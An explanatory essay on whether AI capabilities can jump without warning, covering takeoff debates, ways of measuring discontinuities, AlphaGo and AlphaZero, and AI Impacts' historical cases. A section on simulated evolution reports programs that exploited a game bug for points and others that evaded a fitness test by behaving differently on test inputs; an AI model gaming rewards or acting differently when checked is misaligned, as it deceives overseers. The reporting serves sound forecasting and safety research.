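# Can AI capabilities jump without warning? Human ingenuity, surprise and discontinuous progress

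## What counts as a capability jump and what counts as a surprise

People who forecast AI progress disagree about whether AI systems can become much more capable all at once. Some think AI advances at the pace of the engineers who build it, with each system improving modestly on the last, and that anyone who follows the field closely can see roughly what is coming. Others think a system can suddenly gain a capability, meaning success at some class of tasks, and that its makers may find out only afterwards.

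In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson defended the gradual view against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected an abrupt "takeoff". Takeoff is the field's word for the passage from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later took over the gradualist side, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Although he favored the gradual view, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

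The disagreement matters because preparation takes time. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). That procedure works if a test reveals the danger and the company has time to respond. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) describes two ways of dealing with AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. Developers can try to guarantee beforehand that no system ever will, or they can detect such systems as they appear and shut them down. The second approach is reasonable while each new system is only slightly stronger than its predecessors, including the ones that monitor it. If a new system is suddenly much stronger, developers need to have made it safe beforehand.

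Governments have a related problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Rules written too early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for good evidence leaves people exposed to risk. Waiting is more dangerous the faster a capability can arrive.

### How developers train a model

Modern AI models learn their skills through training rather than having them programmed by hand. Developers start with a network of simple processing units, arranged in layers and joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths, plus some similar numbers, are the model's parameters, and a leading model has billions or trillions of them. To make a language model, developers run enormous quantities of text through the network, which predicts each next word. When a prediction is poor, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. This stage, pre-training,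 takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass a program's checks.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations, and training compute for the most compute-intensive models had been growing about fivefold a year.

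Loss and benchmark scores are two common measures of AI performance. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If the model gave probability *p* to the word that came next, the loss on that word is −ln *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is 1/2 and 4.6 when *p* is 1/100. Developers average this over a large amount of text. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as graduate-level science questions or software bugs to fix, that researchers use to score and compare systems.

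A model's loss can be predictable even when its benchmark scores are not. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes how developers can use fitted formulas known as scaling laws to forecast a large model's loss on a broad range of text, but cannot forecast well which specific things the model will be able to do. A training run can therefore match its predicted loss and still produce a model whose abilities surprise its developers.

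### Trends, slopes, speed and surprise

People call at least four different kinds of event a "sudden" advance. Suppose the best AI score on a test has risen by 2 points a year for a decade.

Suppose the best system gains 30 points the next year, and after that the gains go back to 2 a year. That is a jump, or discontinuity, meaning a single advance equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. A jump need not surprise anyone. The developer might have announced two years ahead that it was preparing a training run of unprecedented size, and forecasters might have predicted a gain of about 30 points.

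Now suppose the industry triples its spending, says so publicly, and the test score gains 6 points a year from then on. This is an acceleration, a lasting change in the slope. The first year puts the score only two years ahead of schedule, so no single year stands out much, but after a decade the score is 40 points higher than it would have been at the old rate.

Progress can also be extremely fast without any change in the trend. If a score has doubled every six months since the test began and continues to do so, it grows about a thousandfold in five years. Anyone could have predicted this growth by extending a straight line on a logarithmic plot. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* gives the real example of one family of image generators, which produced crude black-and-white faces in 2014 and nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018. The improvement came in many small steps, and no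 project leapt far ahead of the one before.

The remaining event is a surprise, an outcome to which informed people had given a low probability. In the earlier example of a test on which scores rise 2 points a year, this year's gain might take the best system from 59 to 61, where 60 is a pass. If most experts had expected progress to stall and put the chance of a pass at 5 percent, the result would surprise them because their forecasts were wrong, even though the trend had continued unchanged.

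These cases are invented, but the history of technology has real ones. The first successful test of an intercontinental missile, in 1957, cut the time for sending a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that somebody watching rockets could plausibly have forecast this. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it cannot cross an ocean unless it is going thousands of miles an hour. Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough, are an example of the reverse. In 1986 physicists found one that worked at around 30 kelvin. This was not radically above the trend in record temperatures, but it was a surprise because it was right at the limit that accepted theory seemed to impose, and because people did not expect to find such a superconductor among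 ceramics.

### Measuring a jump in years

To compare jumps across different technologies, one needs a common unit. The research group AI Impacts uses years of progress, and built a historical data set with it, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The size of a jump is the gain beyond trend, divided by the earlier yearly rate:

size in years = (total gain − yearly rate × years elapsed) ÷ yearly rate

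For the test above, the trend accounts for 2 of the 30 points. The remaining 28 points equal 14 years of progress at the trend rate of 2 points a year, so this is a 14-year jump.

The size of a jump is the number of years of progress it represents at the previous rate, minus the years that actually passed. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a record that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. If a record stands still for a century and then makes up exactly the century's expected progress at once, the jump is zero. This is debatable, since people living through it would certainly notice, but subtracting the elapsed time keeps a long gap between records from being counted as a jump.

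AI Impacts calls a jump a substantial discontinuity if it equals more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and a large one if it equals more than a hundred. It calls a jump "robust" only if the earlier trend was clear enough for a departure from it to mean much. A departure from a line drawn through three scattered points means little. AI Impacts usually requires two jumps in a row before it concludes that a new, faster trend has begun.

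Measuring jumps in years of past progress has a weakness in a fast-moving field like AI, where the absence of ten-year jumps is less reassuring than it sounds. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement in which AI systems completed software tasks that take a human expert 30 minutes, with an 80% success rate. The length of task they could complete at that rate was doubling about every seven months. Ten years of such progress would be about 17 doublings, or a roughly 145,000-fold increase. A ten-year jump would therefore have meant going overnight from half-hour tasks to tasks that take one person about 36 working years. A one-year jump would not count as substantial, but it would still have more than tripled the task length without warning.

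### How the choice of metric makes or hides a jump

The calculation also depends on what one measures and what curve one fits to it. Suppose a record rose from 50 to 100 over ten years and then reached 200 in the eleventh. With a linear trend of 5 a year, the jump is 19 years. With an exponential trend that doubles every decade, it is 9 years, which is below the threshold. Grace encountered this problem with the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship about five times as heavy as any ship before it. The ship was about 400 years early against a linear or exponential trend, but 11 to 13 years early against the even steeper curve that naval ship sizes had been following.

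Percentages cause a similar problem. Suppose a system answers 80 percent of questions correctly one year, 90 percent the next and 99 percent the year after. Progress looks steady in percentage points, with gains of 10 and then 9. But its error rate halved in the first year and fell tenfold in the second, which is more than three halvings.

A score that starts at zero causes a worse problem. If the earlier rate was zero, the formula divides by zero, and any gain counts as an infinite number of years. The zero may also hide a lot of improvement. Suppose a task has ten steps and a system gets credit only if every step is right. At 50 percent reliability per step, it completes about one task in a thousand, which would look like zero on most charts. At 80 percent it completes 11 percent of them, and at 95 percent about 60 percent. Someone who looked only at finished tasks would report that the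 skill had appeared suddenly.

Thresholds of usefulness have a similar effect outside the laboratory. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. The first to cross non-stop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record jumped by years of accumulated improvement at once. Grace estimates that a Wright Flyer with enough range would have been only about six years ahead of progress in ship speeds in 1903.

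Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff is that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The essay *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI could develop slowly and still fail this test. Suppose AI produces 1 unit of a 100-unit economy, and its output grows at a constant rate, quadrupling every year, while the rest of the economy stays the same size. Total output grows by 3 percent in the first year, 12 percent in the second and 42 percent in the third, then more than doubles in the fourth, with no four-year doubling beforehand.

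Whether a technology has jumped is a factual question once a metric is chosen. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram but, by Grace's uncertain estimates, no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Both comparisons are useful, to different people. A claim that AI has or hasn't jumped is incomplete without a metric, and ideally it also gives a reason to care about that metric.

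### Why "continuous" is a misleading name

Writers on AI often call the gradual view "continuous", but in mathematics a continuous curve is one without breaks, and it can still rise almost vertically. Discontinuous changes can also be easy to predict, like the steps of a staircase. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* uses Mount Everest as an example of a slope that is continuous but dangerous to ski down. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with no break in the curve.

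"Slow" is also a misleading word for smooth progress. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon argues that smooth progress may well take less calendar time than abrupt progress, because AI would start contributing to AI research earlier. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* defines progress as continuous if it roughly matches an extrapolation from the past, so that no single project gets far ahead of the rest. This definition combines the pace of progress with the size of one project's lead, which can vary separately. A whole field could jump at once if everyone adopted the same technique in the same month, and one country or company can hold an overwhelming lead without any jump, as in the essay's example of industrial nations that could make rifles when others could not.

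### Three claims about human ingenuity

People often expect gradual progress because they think human ingenuity constrains AI. That can mean that people must supply the ideas, that people can foresee the results, or that progress can go no faster than human research. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

People invented the training methods in use today, but the training process, rather than a programmer, finds the patterns that a model relies on, so it is debatable how much of the resulting skill to credit to people. Even if every idea does come from a person, progress can still be abrupt, because a single idea may bring as much improvement as a decade of ordinary progress. For example, Bengio and colleagues mention that language models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

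People can invent a method without foreseeing what it will produce. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. Progress could also remain predictable even if AI systems one day supplied most of the ideas, with scores following a trend that any outsider could extend.

The claim about speed concerns who does the work and how quickly. AI tools already write training code and generate training data for their developers. If they take over much more of the research, progress could become faster than human researchers could manage by themselves, but it could still be smooth and follow a schedule that people had forecast. A forecaster can therefore reject altogether the idea that human researchers limit the speed of progress, and still expect progress to keep accelerating without jumps.

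## Whether a machine can exceed what its makers put into it

The belief that people must supply everything a machine achieves is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" (notes reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology).

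Lovelace claimed that people have to supply the engine's method, but she did not mean that they would foresee its results. Astronomers had separately calculated about 295 quantities describing irregularities in the Moon's motion, and their results agreed exactly on only 101. She thought the engine could prevent such errors, because its users need to know only the steps of a calculation and need never have carried them out. She even imagined inventing formulas arbitrarily to see what results the engine would produce, though she expected little more from this than "philosophical amusement".

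The computing pioneer Alan Turing (1950) answered a different version of the claim, that a machine can never surprise anyone. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote. He admitted that this was largely because he calculated too little, or too carelessly, to know what to expect.

The admission is a problem for his reply. Someone who multiplies two eight-digit numbers on a calculator doesn't know the answer beforehand, but nobody would say the calculator had an idea. Surprise may show only that the observer failed to work out the consequences of what they already knew. Turing expected critics to attribute his surprise to a creative act of his own, and thought they would then be arguing about consciousness instead. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

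This is a weak defence of machine originality but a good argument about foresight. A forecaster needs to know what a machine will do, regardless of who deserves the credit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) cites a well-known result in computer science that the outcome of many programs can't be predicted without running them. Turing had written a small program that returned one sixteen-digit number when given another, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from the earlier ones. Someone with the program's text could do it, but only by carrying out the same steps as the machine.

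Turing made a stronger case when he discussed machines that learn. An ordinary programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every step. Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, though still able to predict its behavior to some extent. For example, people can order a machine to learn translation without knowing how to translate themselves.

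### Modern versions of the objection

A language model learns to predict text that people wrote, so it may seem that even a perfect one would write only as well as people do. A milder version of this argument treats human ability as a soft cap. Teenagers learn calculus far more easily than Newton and Leibniz invented it, because copying is easier than discovering. AI might likewise reach human level quickly by learning from text in which people have already distilled their discoveries, then slow down once it has to learn new things directly from the world. If so, AI could surpass people but would be unlikely to leap far beyond them.

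In Mind Matters' *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?*, Eric Holloway put the limit in mathematical terms using a theorem called the data processing inequality. If someone computes Z from a data set X alone, Z cannot carry more information about a quantity Y than X does. Holloway concluded that AI can only reduce the information in its data.

The theorem is true, but it ignores how much computation it takes to extract information. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position. In the theorem's sense, anyone who has the rules has all the information about good chess, and a grandmaster's lifetime of study adds none. But chess players lack the computation to extract it. Holloway also expected AI progress to stall, perhaps soon, as transistors approached their minimum size, but it has not stalled.

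The essay *AI and the doomsday scenario* accepts that AI can improve a great deal within the bounds people set through its objective, network design, data and physical machinery. But it argues that great discoveries come from new concepts that change those bounds, and asks what loss function would lead to the discovery of evolution or quantum mechanics. Ptolemy and Copernicus predicted the positions of planets using epicycles, which are circles that move along other circles, and astronomers added more of them when predictions disagreed with observations. A computer could have continued this way and produced excellent predictions without finding Kepler's laws or Newton's gravity.

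This is a fair warning about narrow objectives, but it doesn't show that a fixed objective rules out new concepts. An objective that rewarded brevity as well as accuracy would favor Kepler's single ellipse over dozens of circles, although a person would have had to think of rewarding brevity. Natural selection is a harder case for the essay, since it favors whatever reproduces and yet, on the usual scientific account, produced Newton. The essay leaves open whether evolution did this unaided. By late 2026 AI systems had proved several famous conjectures, but people had already posed them, so the proofs don't show whether AI can come up with the concepts for the next great theory.

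The essay also argues that major advances come through abrupt changes rather than continuous improvement, and it questions whether AI can make such advances. Someone who accepted this account but thought AI would learn to make them would have a reason to expect jumps.

### Imitating people without stopping at their level

A model can sometimes beat the people it imitates by giving their most common answer. Suppose eleven doctors each get 70 percent of yes-or-no diagnoses right and make their mistakes independently. A model that learned to predict their answers and always gave the most common one would be correct about 92 percent of the time. This advantage shrinks as the doctors' mistakes overlap. If all eleven learned the same false rule at medical school, the model would repeat it.

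Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a more ambitious argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. To predict text very well, he argued, a model has to capture the reality that led people to write it, including their thoughts and feelings. It could then extrapolate how someone wiser than any actual author would respond. He thought this would take a model some distance past human ability, but not without limit.

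Text contains more than people's opinions, which helps his case. A hospital record may contain a doctor's guess followed by the result of a laboratory test, and a model that predicts the test result well has to learn something about the disease as well as about the doctor. The argument alone doesn't establish how far such extrapolation goes, which is an empirical question.

A machine can also get past the human level by learning through trial and error instead of imitating people. This requires a way to check results, and checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Turing gave the example of looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Someone who counts up from 51 has to try 30 numbers before reaching 81, but anyone given the answer can confirm in seconds that 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81. Turing described learning as a search for behavior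 that satisfies a teacher. The teacher has to recognize success but doesn't need to know how to achieve it.

### AlphaGo and Move 37

The board game Go suits this kind of learning well because its rules determine who has won. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and about 10¹⁷⁰ positions are possible. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, decades of work had brought Go programs only to the level of human amateurs.

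DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network on games between human experts to predict which moves an expert was likely to play. AlphaGo then played against versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made winning choices more likely. A value network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo used both networks to guide a search through possible continuations. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one.

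In the second game AlphaGo played Move 37, which professional commentators at first took for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. AlphaGo had a model of human play. According to a commentary quoted by Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would choose that move.

AlphaGo played Move 37 anyway because its search explores moves for which *Q* + *U* is large. *Q* is the average estimated result of the continuations examined so far. *U* is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the probability given to the move by the policy network, which learned by imitation, and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried the move. A move with a tiny *P* therefore gets little attention at first. Bailey reasons in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that Move 37 must have had a very high estimated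 value to overcome its low probability.

Human players can also find unlikely moves. In the fourth game, Lee Sedol played Move 78, which helped him win. Google DeepMind gives it the same odds as Move 37, one in ten thousand. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), describes Move 37 as going beyond the imitation of experts, but adds that "true original invention will require something more". His example of such invention is creating a game as deep and elegant as Go.

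### Learning without human games

AlphaGo had begun with human games, so a skeptic could trace its skill back to people. DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how it started with random play and knew only the rules. In each position it ran a search of 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually found better moves than its neural network suggested by itself. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better choices to learn from.

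After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves, which comes close to a direct test of the imitation argument. The network trained on human moves was stronger at first and remained better at predicting them, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

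Training on human data can slow a system's progress without limiting it to human level. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, plus human games and hand-built features, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, beat Master 89–11. Much of the larger AlphaGo Zero's strength came from search. It was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 with its network alone, on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games.

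DeepMind then applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, the Japanese game shogi, and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, which judged positions using rules written by its programmers.

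The four hours are a little misleading, since DeepMind used 5,000 specialized chips to generate the practice games. People had also written the rules into the system, designed the network, chosen the search method and decided that winning was the goal. *AI and the doomsday scenario* is right that people supply these things, but they did not supply the knowledge of which chess moves are good, and that is where AlphaZero surpassed them. Board games can also be simulated quickly and have clear winners, whereas in medicine or politics a trial can take years, and people may disagree about whether it succeeded.

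### When the result satisfies the wrong goal

Researchers can write down a goal without foreseeing what will satisfy it. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 examples of this from simulated evolution, in which a computer copies a set of designs with random changes, scores the copies on a measure the researcher chose, and uses the best to produce the next generation.

In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk or crawl by rewarding average speed over ten simulated seconds. He got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because falling is fast. Another team evolved a player for an Atari game, and it found an unknown bug that gave it almost unlimited points, raising the record from around 24,000 to nearly a million. On a chart of scores this would be an enormous jump, but the player had become hardly any better at the game as its designers intended it.

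Other results were legitimate solutions. Researchers wanted a six-legged robot to walk despite damage, so they evolved gaits for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot could not walk if its feet never touched the ground, but evolution produced a simulated robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit to tell two electrical signals apart, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. When he disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse. It apparently relied on subtle electromagnetic effects that a human designer would not have considered.

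We can't estimate from these stories how often such surprises happen, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection and relied on researchers' own reports of being surprised. They also warn about hindsight bias, since a result like the falling creatures looks obvious once someone has explained it. Still, a few clear cases are enough to refute the idea that whoever writes the procedure and chooses the goal can foresee the outcome.

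### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, draws a broader conclusion from seventy years of AI research. He argues that researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their systems, which helped for a while. Then progress leveled off, and general methods that could use much more computation overtook those systems. In chess, massive search beat programs built around human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-coded knowledge about words and the vocal tract. Sutton expects two general methods, search and learning, to keep benefiting from more computation.

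Sutton concedes quite a lot to his opponents, since he wants people to build in "meta-methods", or methods for discovering things, and leave the discoveries to the machine. People still have to find methods that improve with scale, which can take decades. Good design mattered even in AlphaGo Zero. When Silver and colleagues compared network designs on the same set of games, switching to a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. At the usual Elo odds, a 600-point lead means winning about 97 percent of games. Sutton's short essay also relies on examples he chose, and it doesn't measure how much of AI's progress has come from human ideas.

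Sutton's lesson can support arguments for or against sudden jumps in capability. If computation drives progress and gets cheaper at a steady rate, capabilities might improve steadily too. But Sutton also describes fields stalling until an opposing approach brings a breakthrough, and that switch could be abrupt.

### Unforeseen results and sudden ones

People can choose a search process without foreseeing its results. They can supply the goal, the rules and the learning method, as Lovelace said they must, and get skills that they neither possess nor expected. But we can infer little from this about whether the skills will arrive suddenly.

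AlphaGo Zero rose from random play to far above the human level in three days, but Silver and colleagues report that its learning curve was smooth. Progress that was steady hour by hour would appear as a single point on a chart of the best Go programs by year. DeepMind's own versions also improved fairly evenly at first. The version that beat the European champion in October 2015 was rated 3,144, the one that beat Lee Sedol five months later was rated 3,739, and Master reached 4,858 about ten months after that. The gain was a little over 110 points a month in both intervals. Google DeepMind says AlphaGo's victory came a decade before experts had thought possible, which would make it a surprise but wouldn't be enough to show that capability had jumped.

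Simulated evolution gives less reassuring examples. Richard Lenski and his colleagues evolved small programs that were rewarded for performing logical operations, the hardest of which was checking whether two numbers were equal. About half the populations evolved this ability. In several cases, mutations along the way made the programs worse, and in two cases a mutation halved their fitness. A later mutation then completed the operation. Someone watching only the fitness score would have seen it fall before the new skill appeared.

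A test can also miss progress that has already happened. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his evolving programs from copying themselves any faster, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The rate of copying held steady for a while and then began to rise. His test always used the same inputs, and evolution had favored programs that passed it by not copying themselves when they received those inputs, but copied themselves faster everywhere else.

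Turing used a pile of nuclear fuel to illustrate how a small change might have a sudden effect. The disturbance from one incoming neutron dies away if the pile is below the critical size, but keeps growing if the pile is large enough. He suggested that most minds are like the smaller pile, because an idea put into them produces on average less than one idea in reply, and he asked whether a machine could be like the larger one. He had no evidence that it could, and said the comparison was not a convincing argument.

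## How often other technologies have jumped

The history of technology offers some evidence about jumps, whereas Turing's nuclear pile was only an illustration. If records for speed, size or strength had almost never leapt ahead of their trend, we would want a special reason to expect AI to be different. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers at AI Impacts investigated how easy such leaps are to find and where they tend to happen.

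They began with around ninety suggestions. They asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for graphs that rose abruptly, and offered a reward for strong cases ($50 to $500, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*). For each invention, they looked for quantities it might have changed. A new cotton gin, which pulls the seeds out of cotton, might change how much cotton a worker can clean in a day or the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth. They dropped many suggestions for lack of data and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

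A researcher estimated the earlier trend at each point by choosing either a straight line or an exponential curve for the record so far, starting where the current phase of growth seemed to begin. The yearly rate was the average growth between the first and last points of that phase. According to AI Impacts, the researchers didn't generally search for better-fitting curves. They then measured each jump and judged whether it was robust.

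That last step removes some silly results. For example, Columbus crossed the Atlantic much faster on his second voyage than on his first, which counts as a 1,465-year jump in crossing speed. AI Impacts attributes the difference to factors such as luck, experience, and the fact that he was trying to get there the second time.

Ten events passed the test and were worth more than a century of earlier progress:

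| Date | Event | Record | Jump, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | size of ships | about 400 |
| 1858 | first transatlantic telegraph | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | second transatlantic telegraph | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| First World War | Paris Gun | altitude | 227 |
| 1919 | first non-stop transatlantic flight | crossing speed | 351 |
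| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | length of bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | nuclear weapons | explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | intercontinental missile | speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | a ceramic superconductor | highest working temperature | 140 |

Another 53 events were smaller or less certain. Five were robust jumps of ten to a hundred years, and the other 48 departed from trends too noisy or sparse for the departure to mean much. Grace expects many small errors in the data, but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

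Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust jump. The trends averaged 0.001 such jumps per year, which would mean about a 1 percent chance of one in a decade. But 1.4 percent of new data points were large, robust jumps, and at that rate a field that broke its record ten times in a decade would have about a 13 percent chance of one. Because AI breaks records often, its estimated chance of a jump depends a lot on whether one uses the rate per year or the rate per record.

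### Two jumps from new physics

Engineers can rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years of gunpowder and its successors, the best rating rose from around 0.5 to around 2. The first nuclear weapons rated about 4,500. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. Assuming a linear trend or leaving out early gunpowder still gives more than three thousand years.

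It is unclear, though, whether the first nuclear weapons improved explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, making one more bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole Manhattan Project is spread over the first nine bombs. Ordinary TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison favors TNT a bit, because its price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. Explosive power per dollar did improve later. An American plan from 2013 works out at roughly $400 a ton, although some of those weapons may be refurbished old ones.

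AI Impacts thinks the jump was sudden mainly because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so a device that used them was likely to be far more powerful for its weight than earlier explosives. People often attribute the suddenness to critical mass instead, the threshold amount of material that a chain reaction needs.

Spending also rose abruptly, with the Manhattan Project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. But AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* points out that the United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as people realized it was feasible, rather than saving up for it first. The bomb therefore seems to have been worth building even before that discovery. If physicists had understood fission fifty years earlier, progress might have come in smaller, visible steps over a long period.

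The record temperature for superconductivity jumped because of a new kind of material. It had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year when the first of the new ceramics reached 35 kelvin in 1986. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts this as a 26-year jump. The next year, a related ceramic reached 93 kelvin. That 58-kelvin gain would have taken about 141 years at the old rate but took one, making it a 140-year jump. Afterwards the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

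The bigger jump came from the follow-up to the original discovery. The figure of 140 years is calculated as if people in 1987 still expected gains of 0.41 kelvin a year, because the method uses a faster trend only after a second jump. A physicist who had read about the 1986 result would probably have expected faster progress.

### A large ship and a long cable

Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the engineer of the *Great Eastern*, wanted to build an enormous ship, and an iron hull let him make it larger than wood could bear. The design relied on no new physics. The ship was a commercial failure. Its owners never filled its holds, and after years of losses they sold it to a company that used it to lay cables. Nobody built a longer ship for about forty years.

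AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares the *Great Eastern* with the largest British warships because there is no full record of the largest ships before it. On an exponential trend, the ship was 416 years early by cargo measurement and 407 by weight. A steeper curve reduces this to 11 or 13 years, but that curve goes to infinity around 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could have been much further ahead of it, whatever its size. The result also depends on which dimension is measured. *Discontinuous Progress*, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, uses the ship's length and finds that it was about 40 years early.

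The transatlantic telegraph shows how a threshold can produce a jump. Telegraphs already worked on land, but a cable that stops halfway across an ocean delivers nothing, so before 1858 news from New York could reach London no faster than a ship could carry it, which meant a wait of more than a week. The first cable needed about 16 hours to send a 98-word message, was slower than a ship for texts of more than about 1,400 words, and failed within weeks. Even so, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts it more than two thousand years ahead of trend for a 140-character message, a somewhat arbitrary choice of length.

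The jump disappears on a broader measure that engineers use, the amount of information a line can carry per second multiplied by the distance it can carry it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of even ten years in that product between 1840 and 2015. Both results can be right. An investor in telegraph companies might have cared more about the broader measure, while a diplomat with an urgent note for London in 1858 would have cared about the one that jumped.

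### Famous inventions that broke no trend

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* found no jump of more than ten years in American syphilis deaths or cases. Doctors first treated a patient with penicillin in 1941, American companies were mass-producing it by 1944, and deaths from syphilis became much rarer. But the fastest fall in deaths came slightly before any plausible wide use of the drug.

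Part of the explanation is that an effective treatment already existed. Patients who took the earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", seem to have done nearly as well as those who took penicillin, though the earlier drug was terrible to take. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and syphilis* says there may have been abrupt progress in the overall costs of treatment, or in how well a drug worked when patients who refused it or gave up are included. The researchers found both too hard to evaluate, so penicillin may have caused a jump that can't be detected in the available data.

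Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 is estimated to have put the amount of cotton cleaned per person per day 10 to 25 years ahead of the previous trend, but the data are poor. American cotton production was growing extremely fast before the gin and continued on the same path after it. The printing press changed the pace of progress more clearly than it caused a jump. Book production in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years after it.

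### Chess, image recognition and Go

Grace's results include only two AI trends, and neither contains a ten-year jump. For chess, the researchers used ratings from a Swedish association that plays programs against each other. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes regular progress from 1984 to 2018, in which a four-year jump in 2008 stands out. The association moved some programs to much faster computers just as a strong new program took the lead, and both changes seem to have contributed to the jump.

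The other trend comes from ImageNet, a yearly competition in labelling pictures. In 2010 and 2011 every team got at least 25 percent of the images wrong. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got 16.4 percent wrong, while every other team still got at least 25 percent wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* concludes that AlexNet's result was less than ten years ahead of the trend. This is weak evidence, since the trend consists of two years of competition results.

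According to *Discontinuous Progress*, AI Impacts also considered Go particularly important to check, but Go isn't among the published results. Brundage (2016) examined the case in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, shortly before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program Brundage could find. The smallest version, with 48 processors and one graphics chip, was only slightly better than the strongest older programs in DeepMind's comparison. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook's rival program had one or two.

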